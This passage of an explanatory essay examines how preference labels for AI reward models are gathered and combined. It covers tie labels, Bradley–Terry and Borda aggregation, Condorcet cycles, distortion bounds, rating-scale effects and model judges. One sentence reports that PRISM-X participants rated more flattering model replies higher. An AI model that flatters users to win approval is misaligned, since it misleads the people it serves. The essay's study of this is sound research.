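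Asking everyone a second time would distinguish the groups, if people answered afresh. Everyone in the divided group would repeat their first answer, but only 52% of the indifferent group would, since the chance of two matching answers is 0.6² + 0.4². Labellers could also report how much better the chosen reply is, although measuring strength directly has its own difficulties. Meta used such reports for Llama 2, subtracting a margin from the score gap in the loss so that a strongly preferred reply had to outscore the other by more. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as training grew larger.

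Halpern and colleagues report that many developers reduce several people's choices to a majority verdict before training. A 60–40 split then gets the same label as a unanimous vote, which is one reason to consider keeping the minority's labels.

### What a "no preference" label merges

Some labelling screens let people say they prefer neither reply. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the usual treatment, which is to record half a vote for each reply. The loss for such a pair is smallest when the reward model scores both replies equally, so training moves the two scores closer together.

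Treating a tie as a judgment of equal quality is correct if the labeller thinks the two replies are equally good. But people may also choose a tie because they can't compare the replies, have no opinion, or find both unacceptable. A pair of excellent replies and a pair of dangerous ones then produce identical records. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, a tie label on the dangerous pair doesn't train the reward model to lower both.

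An influential early study, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), avoided part of this problem. It asked people to compare short film clips of a system's behaviour and gave them separate buttons for saying that two clips were equally good and that they couldn't compare them. The team recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and left incomparable pairs out of the database. This kept incomparable pairs from being counted as equal, but it also discarded the information that people had found them hard to compare.

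The *small-improvement argument*, which the philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang made prominent, is meant to show that two options can be unequal even when neither is better. Suppose a novelist asks what is wrong with a manuscript. One reply is frank and useful, the other gentle and encouraging, and after some thought a labeller judges neither to be better. Someone then corrects a clumsy sentence in the frank reply. The labeller agrees that the corrected version is better than the original, but still doesn't think it is better than the gentle reply. If the frank and gentle replies had been exactly equal in value, any improvement to one should have put it ahead, so they were not equal.

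Philosophers disagree about what to call this relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some writers call values incommensurable when people can rank them but can't say how far apart they are. Raz's definition requires that even ranking be impossible. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, describes "incommensurability" as covering "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Chang has also argued that the two options may be comparable and "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal.

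Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument doesn't establish incomparability in the strict sense, because vagueness could produce the same pattern. "Better" may be vague enough that it is indeterminate whether the corrected reply is better than the gentle one. The dispute matters less for training, because treating the pair as equal gives a false prediction on any of these accounts. Suppose 90% of people prefer the corrected frank reply to the original. If the reward model has learned to give the original and the gentle reply the same score, it must also predict that 90% will prefer the corrected reply to the gentle one, even though tidying a sentence doesn't settle the conflict between frankness and kindness.

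### Models that allow ties

Statisticians have long had versions of the Bradley–Terry model in which a tie is a separate outcome. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, adapted two of them to language models. Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, assumes that people can't detect very small differences. A reply wins only if it seems better by more than a threshold, α:

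$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B - \alpha).$$

The probability of a tie is whatever remains after subtracting both replies' chances of winning. Davidson's version, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which gives

$$P(A \sim B) = \frac{2\nu\, e^{(r_A + r_B)/2}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + 2\nu\, e^{(r_A + r_B)/2}}.$$

The symbol ∼ stands for a tie, and ν sets how common ties are overall. Chen and colleagues chose α and ν so that equally good replies tie half the time. With those settings, a gap of 2 points lowers the chance of a tie to about 25% in Rao and Kupper's model and 39% in Davidson's.

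Both models can represent a judge who often says "equal", but the chance of a tie depends only on the score gap and is highest when the gap is zero. A tie therefore always counts as evidence that two replies are close in score. As before, the frank and gentle replies get similar scores, and so do two replies that the labeller had no view about or found equally dangerous.

Rao and Kupper's threshold could also explain the novelist case. Suppose there is no random error, the threshold is 1, and the original frank reply scores 0, the gentle one 0.8 and the corrected frank one 1.2. People would notice the correction, since 1.2 exceeds the threshold, but would call both frank versions tied with the gentle reply. This explanation fails if the frank reply is noticeably improved twice in a row and every version still ties with the gentle one. The first and last versions would then be more than 2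 points apart, and no single score lies within 1 point of both. A labelling team could test this with little effort by improving one reply in small steps and seeing how long the tie lasts.

Developers commonly discard ties, as Meta did with similar responses when training Llama 3. Chen and colleagues tested whether keeping them helps in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model. For their translation experiments, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored their quality automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two closest in quality formed a tied pair. Adding tied pairs made the results worse with ordinary DPO, which had to treat one translation as the winner, but not with two versions of DPO that allow for ties. In those versions, the tied pairs also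 kept the trained model closer to its starting point.

*RENEW* (2026) compared leaving ties out with labelling them 0.5 in a maze, a sliding puzzle and the box-pushing game Sokoban, and found small effects in no consistent direction. A program labelled the pairs and declared a tie only when two candidates had exactly the same error, so tied candidates really were equal. The tied translations in Chen and colleagues' study were also close to equal, at least by the automatic measure. Neither study shows what happens when a tie reflects a conflict of values.

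*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) picks out the ties that would most reduce a model's reliance on spurious features, such as length, which predict labels without tracking quality. If two replies are equally good and one is much longer, labelling them a tie teaches the model that length alone doesn't make a reply better. But if a labeller ties a frank reply with a gentle one because the two can't be compared, the label could wrongly teach the model that the difference between frankness and gentleness doesn't matter.

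### Pooled choices and the Borda count

Even labellers with clear preferences often apply different criteria, and the reward model receives no information about who applied which. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input. They proved that a reward model trained on pooled choices ranks replies by their *Borda count*, which here is a reply's average win rate against the others. The proof assumes that developers pick pairs evenly from the available replies, collect unlimited data and let the model give each reply any score.

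Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. At the best fit, moving a reply's score slightly up or down no longer reduces the loss. For any reply *a*, this requires

$$\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_b p(a, b),$$

where *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of people who prefer *a* to *b*, and the sums run over all the replies, counting *a* against itself as one half. The left side is the total win rate that the scores predict and the right side is the actual one. Raising a reply's score always raises its predicted total, so a reply with a higher actual win rate must have the higher score.

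Suppose people compare three replies to the novelist, a frank one (*x*), a tactful one (*y*) and an evasive one (*z*). Sixty per cent rank them, from best to worst, as frank, tactful, evasive. The other 40 per cent rank them tactful, evasive, frank, because they think blunt criticism is worse than saying nothing useful.

| Reply | Against frank | Against tactful | Against evasive | Average win rate |
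|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank (*x*) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tactful (*y*) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Evasive (*z*) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Fitting the formula to these numbers gives the tactful reply the highest score, about 0.31 above the frank one. This implies that 58% of people would choose the tactful reply over the frank one, but only 40% would. No set of three scores can match all the win rates, and this fit gets the most important comparison wrong.

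If the developer removes the evasive reply, only the frank and tactful replies are compared, and the frank reply wins by 60 to 40. Nobody has changed their mind about frankness or tact, so which value prevails depends on whether the developer includes a reply that everyone ranks below the tactful one.

The tactful reply is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank the frank one last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour such compromises over polarising answers. Critics of the rule complain that this tendency rewards blandness. The developer has adopted this rule for settling disagreements, probably without knowing it.

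The rule also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour frankness pretend to prefer the evasive reply, which they like least, to the tactful one, the average win rates become 60% for frank, 50% for evasive and 40% for tactful, and the frank reply wins as they wanted.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the pooled ranking does more harm. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families. The majority find information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, mildly annoying, so the chatbot learns from the pooled choices to leave it out. Poorer students lose advice that might have let them afford college. Averaging each student's gain or loss would instead favour including the information.

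The pooled ranking agrees with average benefit in some cases, for instance when people's individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only comparisons can guarantee this agreement in general, even with unlimited data. They also caution against simply giving more weight to strong feelings, since letting the people with the most extreme preferences decide could be dangerous.

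Their main experiment used an Anthropic dataset in which some labellers chose the more helpful reply and others chose the less harmful one. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a system into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

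To address this, the team had the reward model output a range of possible scores for each reply. A wide range can be a sign that labellers were applying different criteria, even when nobody recorded them. In one version, judging each reply by the bottom of its range cut the jailbreak figure from 32.1% to 13.4% without making the model worse at identifying helpful replies. This scoring method suits cases where caution is a sensible response to disagreement. It would suit the novelist's case less well, because it would penalise the frank reply for being controversial.

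### The replies people can choose from

Developers rarely choose the set of replies with values in mind. They usually sample several from a language model, which tends to produce the same answer in different words. Halpern and colleagues explain that these near-copies can change the scores. In the novelist's case, the tactful reply scores higher than the frank one if the model produces evasive replies more than half as often as each of the others. One proposed correction gives less weight to replies that closely resemble others in the set, but someone still has to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

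Sampling can also leave a value out of the options. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, users' choices can't show who would have preferred a religious one.

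To find out how common this is, researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. One was a model's default reply, and the researchers prepared the other three to represent opposite values and a balance between them. The main analysis placed people and models on a chart with two scales from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. Most people fell near the middle, but every country had substantial numbers in all four quarters of the chart. The English replies of 21 language models fell almost entirely in the secular, autonomy-minded quarter, in a region that covered only 41% of people's scores.

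Sampling four replies from the same model seldom produced a wide range of values. On average, 15% of sets contained at least one traditional reply and 30% contained at least one security-minded reply. Raising the sampling randomness did not reliably add variety, because it changed the wording more than the values. Asking a model in a single prompt to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

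Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could learn the missing values. They took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose the reply that best fitted a given value. When the candidates came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, fine-tuned models expressed that value little better than they had before fine-tuning. When one model had written deliberately varied candidates, the fine-tuned models beat their earlier versions around 70% to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, this is evidence about what models can learn from the candidate sets, but not about whether people would prefer the fine-tuned models.

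The team used the same technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can examine disagreements directly. Varied candidates don't fully solve the problem, because the model that writes them determines how they vary. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that while near-identical pairs yield noisy labels, wide contrasts also have a drawback, because a model that sees only obviously bad alternatives learns coarse distinctions and misses subtle ones.

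Reward models also depart from the Borda proof because one network scores every reply and can't set each score freely. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model, which adds up weighted features of a reply, can rank *B* above *A* even when every labeller prefers *A*. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how often they arise.

### Cycles and models without a single score

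The majority preferences of a group can't always be put in a single ranking. Suppose a third of labellers rank three replies *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst, another third *y*, *z*, *x*, and the rest *z*, *x*, *y*. Two-thirds then prefer *x* to *y*, two-thirds prefer *y* to *z*, and two-thirds prefer *z* to *x*. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, and it can arise even when each labeller is consistent. Every reply wins half its comparisons on average, so a Bradley–Terry reward model gives all three the same score, as it would if every labeller were indifferent.

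*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) estimates how often such cycles occur. Three replies can be ranked in six ways, and about 6% of the ways of dividing a population among those rankings produce a cycle. As the number of replies grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1, if people's rankings vary randomly in the ways the proofs assume. Real opinions tend to be more alike, so cycles are probably rarer in practice.

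A single judge who weighs several criteria can also produce a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on measures such as accuracy, speed and output length, and counted one model as better than another if it won on most of the measures chosen. It found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a well-known test, though this count is generous because a subject was included if any combination of three measures produced a cycle. A labeller who cares about honesty, kindness and brevity could produce a cycle in the same way.

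*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a language model whose forced choices appear incoherent may be switching among several rankings, each coherent by itself. Averaging the model's answers can hide this switching and make a preference look stable when the model behaves quite differently from one conversation to the next.

Developers can avoid the single score by training a model that takes two replies together and predicts which one people will prefer. Such a model can represent preferences that form a cycle. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Halpern and colleagues describe, then uses these predictions to train a language model against rival versions of itself until no rival's replies would be preferred to its own more than half the time. When preferences form a cycle, the trained model varies its replies. In the example with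 three equal groups, it would give each reply a third of the time. If one reply beats every other by a majority, the model always gives that one.

In the novelist's case, that is the frank reply, which beats both others by 60 to 40. Removing the evasive reply doesn't change the result, so this method corrects the oddity in the Borda ranking. It also always gives 40% of people the reply they like least. Keeping the pairwise information makes the cycle visible, but the developer still has to choose a rule for whose preferences prevail.

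### How far comparisons can mislead

Researchers have recently studied how much satisfaction people can lose because training uses only comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each reply has a value between 0 and 1 for each user. It defines *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any system could achieve to the average value the trained system achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average value that was possible.

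The result depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the reply that is better for them. If β is 1, someone comparing the worst possible reply with the best picks the best 73% of the time. If β is 5, the figure is 99%. When each user makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}.$$

This comes to 1.08 for a β of 1 and 2.53 for a β of 5, so at a β of 5 no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the achievable average. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because an occasional wrong choice shows that two replies are close in value. A person who never errs gives the same answer whether the difference is small or large.

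Nash learning matches this limit. The worst case for ordinary RLHF is at least about twice as bad when β is large, and the proofs don't rule out growth as fast as the square of β. When developers also keep the trained model close to its starting point, as they normally do to stop it drifting into nonsense, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of picking the pairs it has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues add that leaderboards such as Arena, which fit one Bradley–Terry model to many users' votes, have the same weakness as RLHF without this constraint.

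These are worst cases, built from populations chosen to defeat the method, so they don't describe the typical loss. They also assume that one person's 0.8 means the same as another's, although comparisons were supposed to make such a shared scale unnecessary. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, report much smaller losses in a test based on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and used other ratings to measure satisfaction. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, where 1 means no loss. A method that used people's group membership to give them different coffees reduced it to 1.08. The distortion can approach 1 if nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite, but the general limit still applies when the system's information about users is unrelated to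 their preferences.

Collecting slightly more information from each person can also help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population, but one is not. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many comparisons per person are needed to rank AI models by average value to users, and notes that even a platform with many comparisons may struggle to get several from the same person.

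*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording how long each choice takes. It uses a standard psychological model in which evidence builds up in a person's mind until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences produce faster answers. If the model is right and everyone has the same threshold, choices and times together reveal the population's average preference, even when each anonymous person chooses only once. In the group of 100 people, quick answers would suggest two camps with strong preferences, while slow answers would suggest that most people were close to indifferent.

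The method worked on simulated data and on an existing set of human choices between rewards at different times. Response times are harder to interpret when people compare two long AI replies, because most of the delay is reading, and a very quick click may come from someone who didn't read them. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to allow for time spent taking in the options. Standard preference datasets don't yet include response times, although a labelling screen could easily record them.

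## Rating scales and numerical scores

Developers can ask labellers to score replies, which measures how strongly they feel more directly than timing their clicks. A labeller who gives one reply 9 out of 10 and another 2 records a wide gap between them. A labeller who gives them 2 and 1 records that both are bad, which a choice between the two cannot show.

Calculating with these numbers requires more assumptions than counting choices. Averaging assumes equal steps, so that the difference between 2 and 3 matters as much as the difference between 8 and 9. Pooling people's scores assumes that they all mean the same thing by a 7. A single score also assumes that everything the labeller cares about fits on one scale from worse to better. Suppose two labellers both treat anything below 4 as harmful. A reply that gets a 2 and an 8 has the same average as one that gets two 5s, even though only the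 first reply struck either labeller as harmful.

### The numbers on the scale

In July 1988 a German polling institute asked 1,032 adults how successful they had been in life. They answered on an eleven-step ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful", numbered from 0 to 10 for some people and from -5 to +5 for others. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, reported that 34% of the first group chose a number from 0 to 5, but only 13% of the second group chose one of the matching steps, from -5 to 0. Converted to a 0 to 10 scale, the averages were 6.4 for the first group and 7.3 for the second.

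The likely reason is that "not at all successful" is ambiguous. Next to a 0 it suggests a lack of notable successes, and next to a -5 it suggests failure. Someone who has done reasonably well without notable successes therefore belongs near the bottom of the scale that starts at 0 but around the middle of the one that starts at -5. People may also dislike giving themselves a negative number, but the shift was just as clear when students anonymously rated their parents' success instead of their own.

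The numbers also changed how people interpreted someone else's answer. Schwarz and colleagues showed 22 students a stranger's rating of satisfaction with their own health. Students who saw a -4 on the scale from -5 to +5 guessed that the stranger had been to the doctor 2.2 times in the past month. Those who saw a 1 on the scale from 0 to 10, which is the same step, guessed 1.0. Schwarz et al. (1994), in *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales*, found the same kind of shift when people rated politicians by post and by telephone, so the numbers can affect people who don't see the scale.

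Schwarz and colleagues advise using negative numbers on a rating scale only when the quality being rated has a real opposite. Strictness has one, since a rule can be too strict or too lax. Harmfulness is less clear, because the opposite of a harmful reply could be a harmless one or one that does some good. Labellers who disagree about this will put a harmless reply at different points on the scale.

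### Choices and prices

If people had a fixed value for each option, they would put the higher price on the option they chose. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) tested this with pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The second gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the bets pay almost the same amount, $3.95 and $3.94.

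The researchers had 173 students choose between the bets in each pair and later name the lowest price they would sell each bet for. Of these students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*. The students described their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

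Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win, since both are amounts of money, and then adjust too little for the odds. When people choose between bets, they have no such starting point and give the odds more weight. In another experiment, 14 men played the bets for real money after long instructions and practice rounds. Six reversed at every opportunity and five did so sometimes. The researchers tried to talk eleven of the men out of it, if necessary by showing how someone could take their winnings by trading the bets back and forth with them. Two still refused to change their answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino as well (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

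In the pair's earlier work, ratings of a bet's attractiveness had followed the odds, as choices did. Prices therefore differed from both ratings and choices, even though ratings are also numbers. By analogy, a labeller who has to price an improvement to an AI reply might give more weight to anything already stated in money, such as a tax saving, and less to tact.

### PRISM and the mismatch between ratings and rankings

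*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings. Its 1,500 participants talked to 21 language models on subjects of their own choosing. Up to four models answered each participant's first message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that people wouldn't fix on particular values or try to match their earlier scores.

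The team used scores because a slider encourages people to give a subjective view and records how strong a preference is, and because researchers can turn scores into rankings but not the reverse. The team accepted that scoring would be harder and noisier than choosing, and that one person's 70 might not mean the same as another's. After each conversation, people also rated the best model on separate qualities, such as how well it wrote, and could answer "N/A" where a quality didn't apply. They then rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice. The two sets of ratings were generally correlated, but not for safety. That makes sense, since a reply can be safe without anyone choosing it for that reason.

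Rankings derived from scores may not match what people say when they compare replies directly. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is an early study of this problem, now mainly of historical interest. People scored single replies from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared the same replies in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The two formats disagreed in 59.4% of 500 comparisons, and in 58% of about 42,000 when GPT-3.5 did both tasks.

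The two formats conflict less than these figures suggest. In about 45% of the human comparisons, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The formats gave opposite winners in only 14%. People also disagreed with each other when using the same format. On direct comparisons, one labeller matched the verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, even when a tie against a winner counted as half a match.

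In a study by Bansal and colleagues, the response format affected which system looked better. They trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. When people compared the picks with a reference model's replies, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people scored the replies instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the score-trained one. A developer who tests a system in the format used to train it may therefore overestimate the improvement.

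In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same 33 people score replies and also choose between them directly, using the same material. The preference implied by a person's scores matched their direct choice 60% of the time, or 88% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either reply. Some of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency, which the experiment couldn't measure because nobody did the same task twice. But only about a quarter of the items that sharply divided people in one format also did so in the other, so the disagreement didn't come from the items alone.

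The best recent evidence comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later. Each person talked to four models side by side, then ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The highest-rated model was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. It was also the model people would pay most for in 72.3% of trials. These matches are closer than the gambling experiments might suggest, perhaps because a conversation contains no sum of money that people could use as a starting point for their price.

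All three formats put the four models in the same overall order. When averaged over many people, the finer rating scale also showed a 1.46-point difference between the two best models that the rankings were too coarse to detect. One of these models was adapted to each person, and the other was trained on everybody's pooled ratings. But people also gave higher ratings to more flattering replies, by 2.25 points for each extra point on a ten-point measure of sycophancy, even after the researchers controlled for length.

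### The case for measuring strength

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers have been collecting the wrong kind of data. They prove that no algorithm using only choices between replies can always find the best model, however many of those choices it is given.

The proof uses two models and two prompts. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a medical question and the other writes the better email. Two developers agree on which reply is better in each case, but one cares more about medicine and the other about email. Their recorded choices are identical, so any algorithm must select the same model for both, and that model will be wrong for one of them. This limit applies even to a single person whose choices contain no errors, whereas Gölz and colleagues' limit on comparisons, described earlier, came from averaging over many users.

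A Bradley–Terry reward model estimates how strongly people prefer one reply to another from how often they choose it, but this can mislead. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone will choose a reply without a spelling mistake over the same reply with one, and nearly everyone will choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The model then treats the two improvements as equally large.

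Their remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. If *w* is that price, the reward model learns by minimising

$$\big(r(x, y') - r(x, y) - w\big)^2,$$

where *r* is the score, *x* the prompt, *y* the worse reply and *y′* the better one. The gap between the two scores has to match the price, so an improvement worth $5 counts as much as five improvements worth $1. Five labellers priced more than 25,000 pairs, without any money changing hands, and reported that it took them roughly 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing.

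In a small test, labellers gave both prices and choices for two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the model they preferred in 90.27% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83.29%. The whole difference comes from the only 48 cases where the two methods gave different answers. In a full training run, the price-trained model favoured the better reply about as often as the choice-trained one, 51.6% against 51.1%. As intended, it did better when the researchers weighted each case by its price, 56.7% against 52.8%, and worse on style, 55.6% against 66.7%.

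The theorem doesn't quite show that developers need numbers. It covers choices between two replies to the same prompt, which don't reveal how much one prompt matters compared with another. A developer could ask about that, for instance by having labellers choose between fixing the medical answer and fixing the email. Whitfill and Slocum asked a question of this kind in a small test, where people chose between whole models. Prices are probably quicker to collect, since a few hundred prompts make tens of thousands of possible pairs.

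### Adding up scores for different criteria

Separate scores for helpfulness, safety and so on relax the assumption of one dimension, but only until someone adds them up. Suppose labellers use whole numbers from 1 to 10. Response P scores 9 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, and response Q scores 6 for both. With *h* for helpfulness, *s* for safety and *k* for the weight on safety, each reply's total is

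$$T = h + k\,s.$$

P gets 9 + 3*k* and Q gets 6 + 6*k*, so Q scores higher whenever *k* is above 1. If the weights are equal, *k* is 1 and both replies total 12. The record of that tie looks the same as a tie between two identical replies, though P may be dangerous and Q is merely ordinary.

Suppose the developer wants safety to have strict priority, so that the safer reply always wins and helpfulness only settles ties. The weight on safety, *k*, must then be more than 9, because a 1-point gain in safety has to outweigh a loss of up to 9 points in helpfulness. With a weight of 8, a reply scoring 10 for helpfulness and 3 for safety gets 34 and beats one scoring 1 and 4, which gets 33. With a weight of 10, the safer reply wins by 41 to 40. On a scale from 1 to 100, the weight would have to exceed 99. On a slider with no smallest step, a weighted sum can't express this priority at all, because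 whatever the weight, a big gain in helpfulness can outweigh a sufficiently tiny gain in safety.

Few developers would want that rule anyway, since it ranks a useless reply above an excellent one that is slightly less safe. A more natural policy is to reject any reply that scores below 5 for safety and then take the most helpful of the rest. No weighted sum can do that, because the policy requires incompatible values for the weight of safety relative to helpfulness. To rank a reply with 1 for helpfulness and 5 for safety above one with 10 and 4, the weight must be above 9. To rank a reply with 10 and 5 above one with 6 and 10, it must be below 0.8.

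Weighting safety and helpfulness equally is itself a decision that 3 points of safety are worth 3 points of helpfulness. Yet going from 3 to 6 for safety might take a reply from dangerous to acceptable, while going from 6 to 9 for helpfulness takes it from decent to very good. And if raters give nearly all replies a safety score between 7 and 9 but use 2 to 9 for helpfulness, helpfulness will decide most comparisons, even if the developer meant the two to count equally.

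### Scales for model judges

Developers and researchers now often use a language model to score material, which makes it easy to try several scales on the same material. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate how toxic or positive sentences were. They used scales of 1 to 7, -3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, and compared the results with people's ratings from 1 to 7.

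The scale from -3 to 3 made the judges overrate toxicity by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to the seven-point scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the models interpreted zero as "neutral", which would be the same mistake Schwarz and colleagues found in people. A harmless sentence should score -3, but a judge that interprets zero as "not toxic" will score it higher.

Across all the scales, prompts and models, a judge's average score differed from the human average by only 0.11 points, but changing the scale alone could move that difference by up to 0.93 points. Errors on single sentences were larger than these average differences, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Most of the toxicity judges were off by more than half a point on a typical sentence.

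In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six somewhat older models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. People and models agreed most on the scale from 0 to 5 and least on the one from 0 to 10. Everyone could use fractions, so the shorter scale allowed just as many answers. In a larger test of the models alone, scores on moral choices changed little between scales, while scores for the quality of open-ended writing changed more.

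Vaugrante and Hagendorff found the opposite pattern, with smaller errors on the 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 scales than on the two seven-point scales. But their human ratings all came from one scale, so their result shows which range helps a model reproduce a fixed answer. Li and colleagues changed the scale for people too, which may have shifted people's own scores. A test like Vaugrante and Hagendorff's would be more useful to a developer replacing human labellers with a model, and one like Li and colleagues' to a developer combining human and model ratings in a single dataset.

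Models may also judge better when they see one reply at a time. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, used a model's scores from 0 to 9 to build training pairs for a smaller model. The smaller model averaged 43.45 on a set of standard tests when the judge had scored each reply separately, and 41.47 when it had scored two replies side by side. He and colleagues recommend training on pairs whose scores differ by a moderate 2 or 3 points and, separately, on pairs with high scores overall. A choice between two replies doesn't show how far apart they are or whether both are good.

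### Whether scores are too noisy

The usual objection to scores is that people give them carelessly or inconsistently. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) tested this by randomly assigning people to a scoring or a comparing version of the same task. Although a set of scores contains an order, the orderings the researchers derived from scores usually contained more errors than the direct comparisons did. Part of the gap may come from counting each tied pair of scores as half an error.

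Dsouza and Kovatchev found that scores were no less reliable than choices. Agreement between people was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices that included how much better the chosen reply was, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Whitfill and Slocum also checked whether their prices were mostly noise. A model trained on prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices, which couldn't have happened if the prices had been random.

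Schwarz and colleagues cite research that found rating scales more reliable when every point is labeled instead of just the two ends. PRISM's slider had labels only at its ends. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave model judges a longer prompt that described each point and included more examples, the average error on toxicity fell from 0.21 to 0.12 points. Ratings of how positive a sentence was, which were already accurate, barely changed.

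Practice items help less consistently. Dsouza and Kovatchev's labellers had an hour of training with examples and still agreed only moderately, though the researchers had deliberately left "quality" undefined. Lichtenstein and Slovic gave the men who played for money up to twelve practice rounds of pricing, and most of them still reversed their preferences. Practice can teach people how to use a form, but it doesn't give them a single value to report if they don't have one.

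The third remedy corrects for each person's habits after the fact. If one labeller's scores run from 60 to 80 and another's from 10 to 100, an analyst can convert each score *x* to

$$z = \frac{x - m}{d},$$

where *m* is that person's average score and *d* the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Whitfill and Slocum did only the division, since their prices already measured differences between replies. Afterwards the labellers' combined prices formed a smooth distribution with a single peak, which they took as a sign that the labellers had become comparable.

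Both steps can also remove real differences. Dividing by the spread of a labeller's scores assumes that everyone feels equally strongly overall, so a labeller who cares a great deal about the replies counts the same as one who hardly cares. Subtracting the labeller's average assumes that everyone saw equally good replies. In PRISM, people wrote their own prompts and met different models, so a low average could mean a harsh labeller or a run of bad replies. If the replies were bad, the correction makes them look ordinary, and the developer can no longer tell that both replies in a pair were bad, which was one reason to ask for scores.

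## Disagreement among annotators

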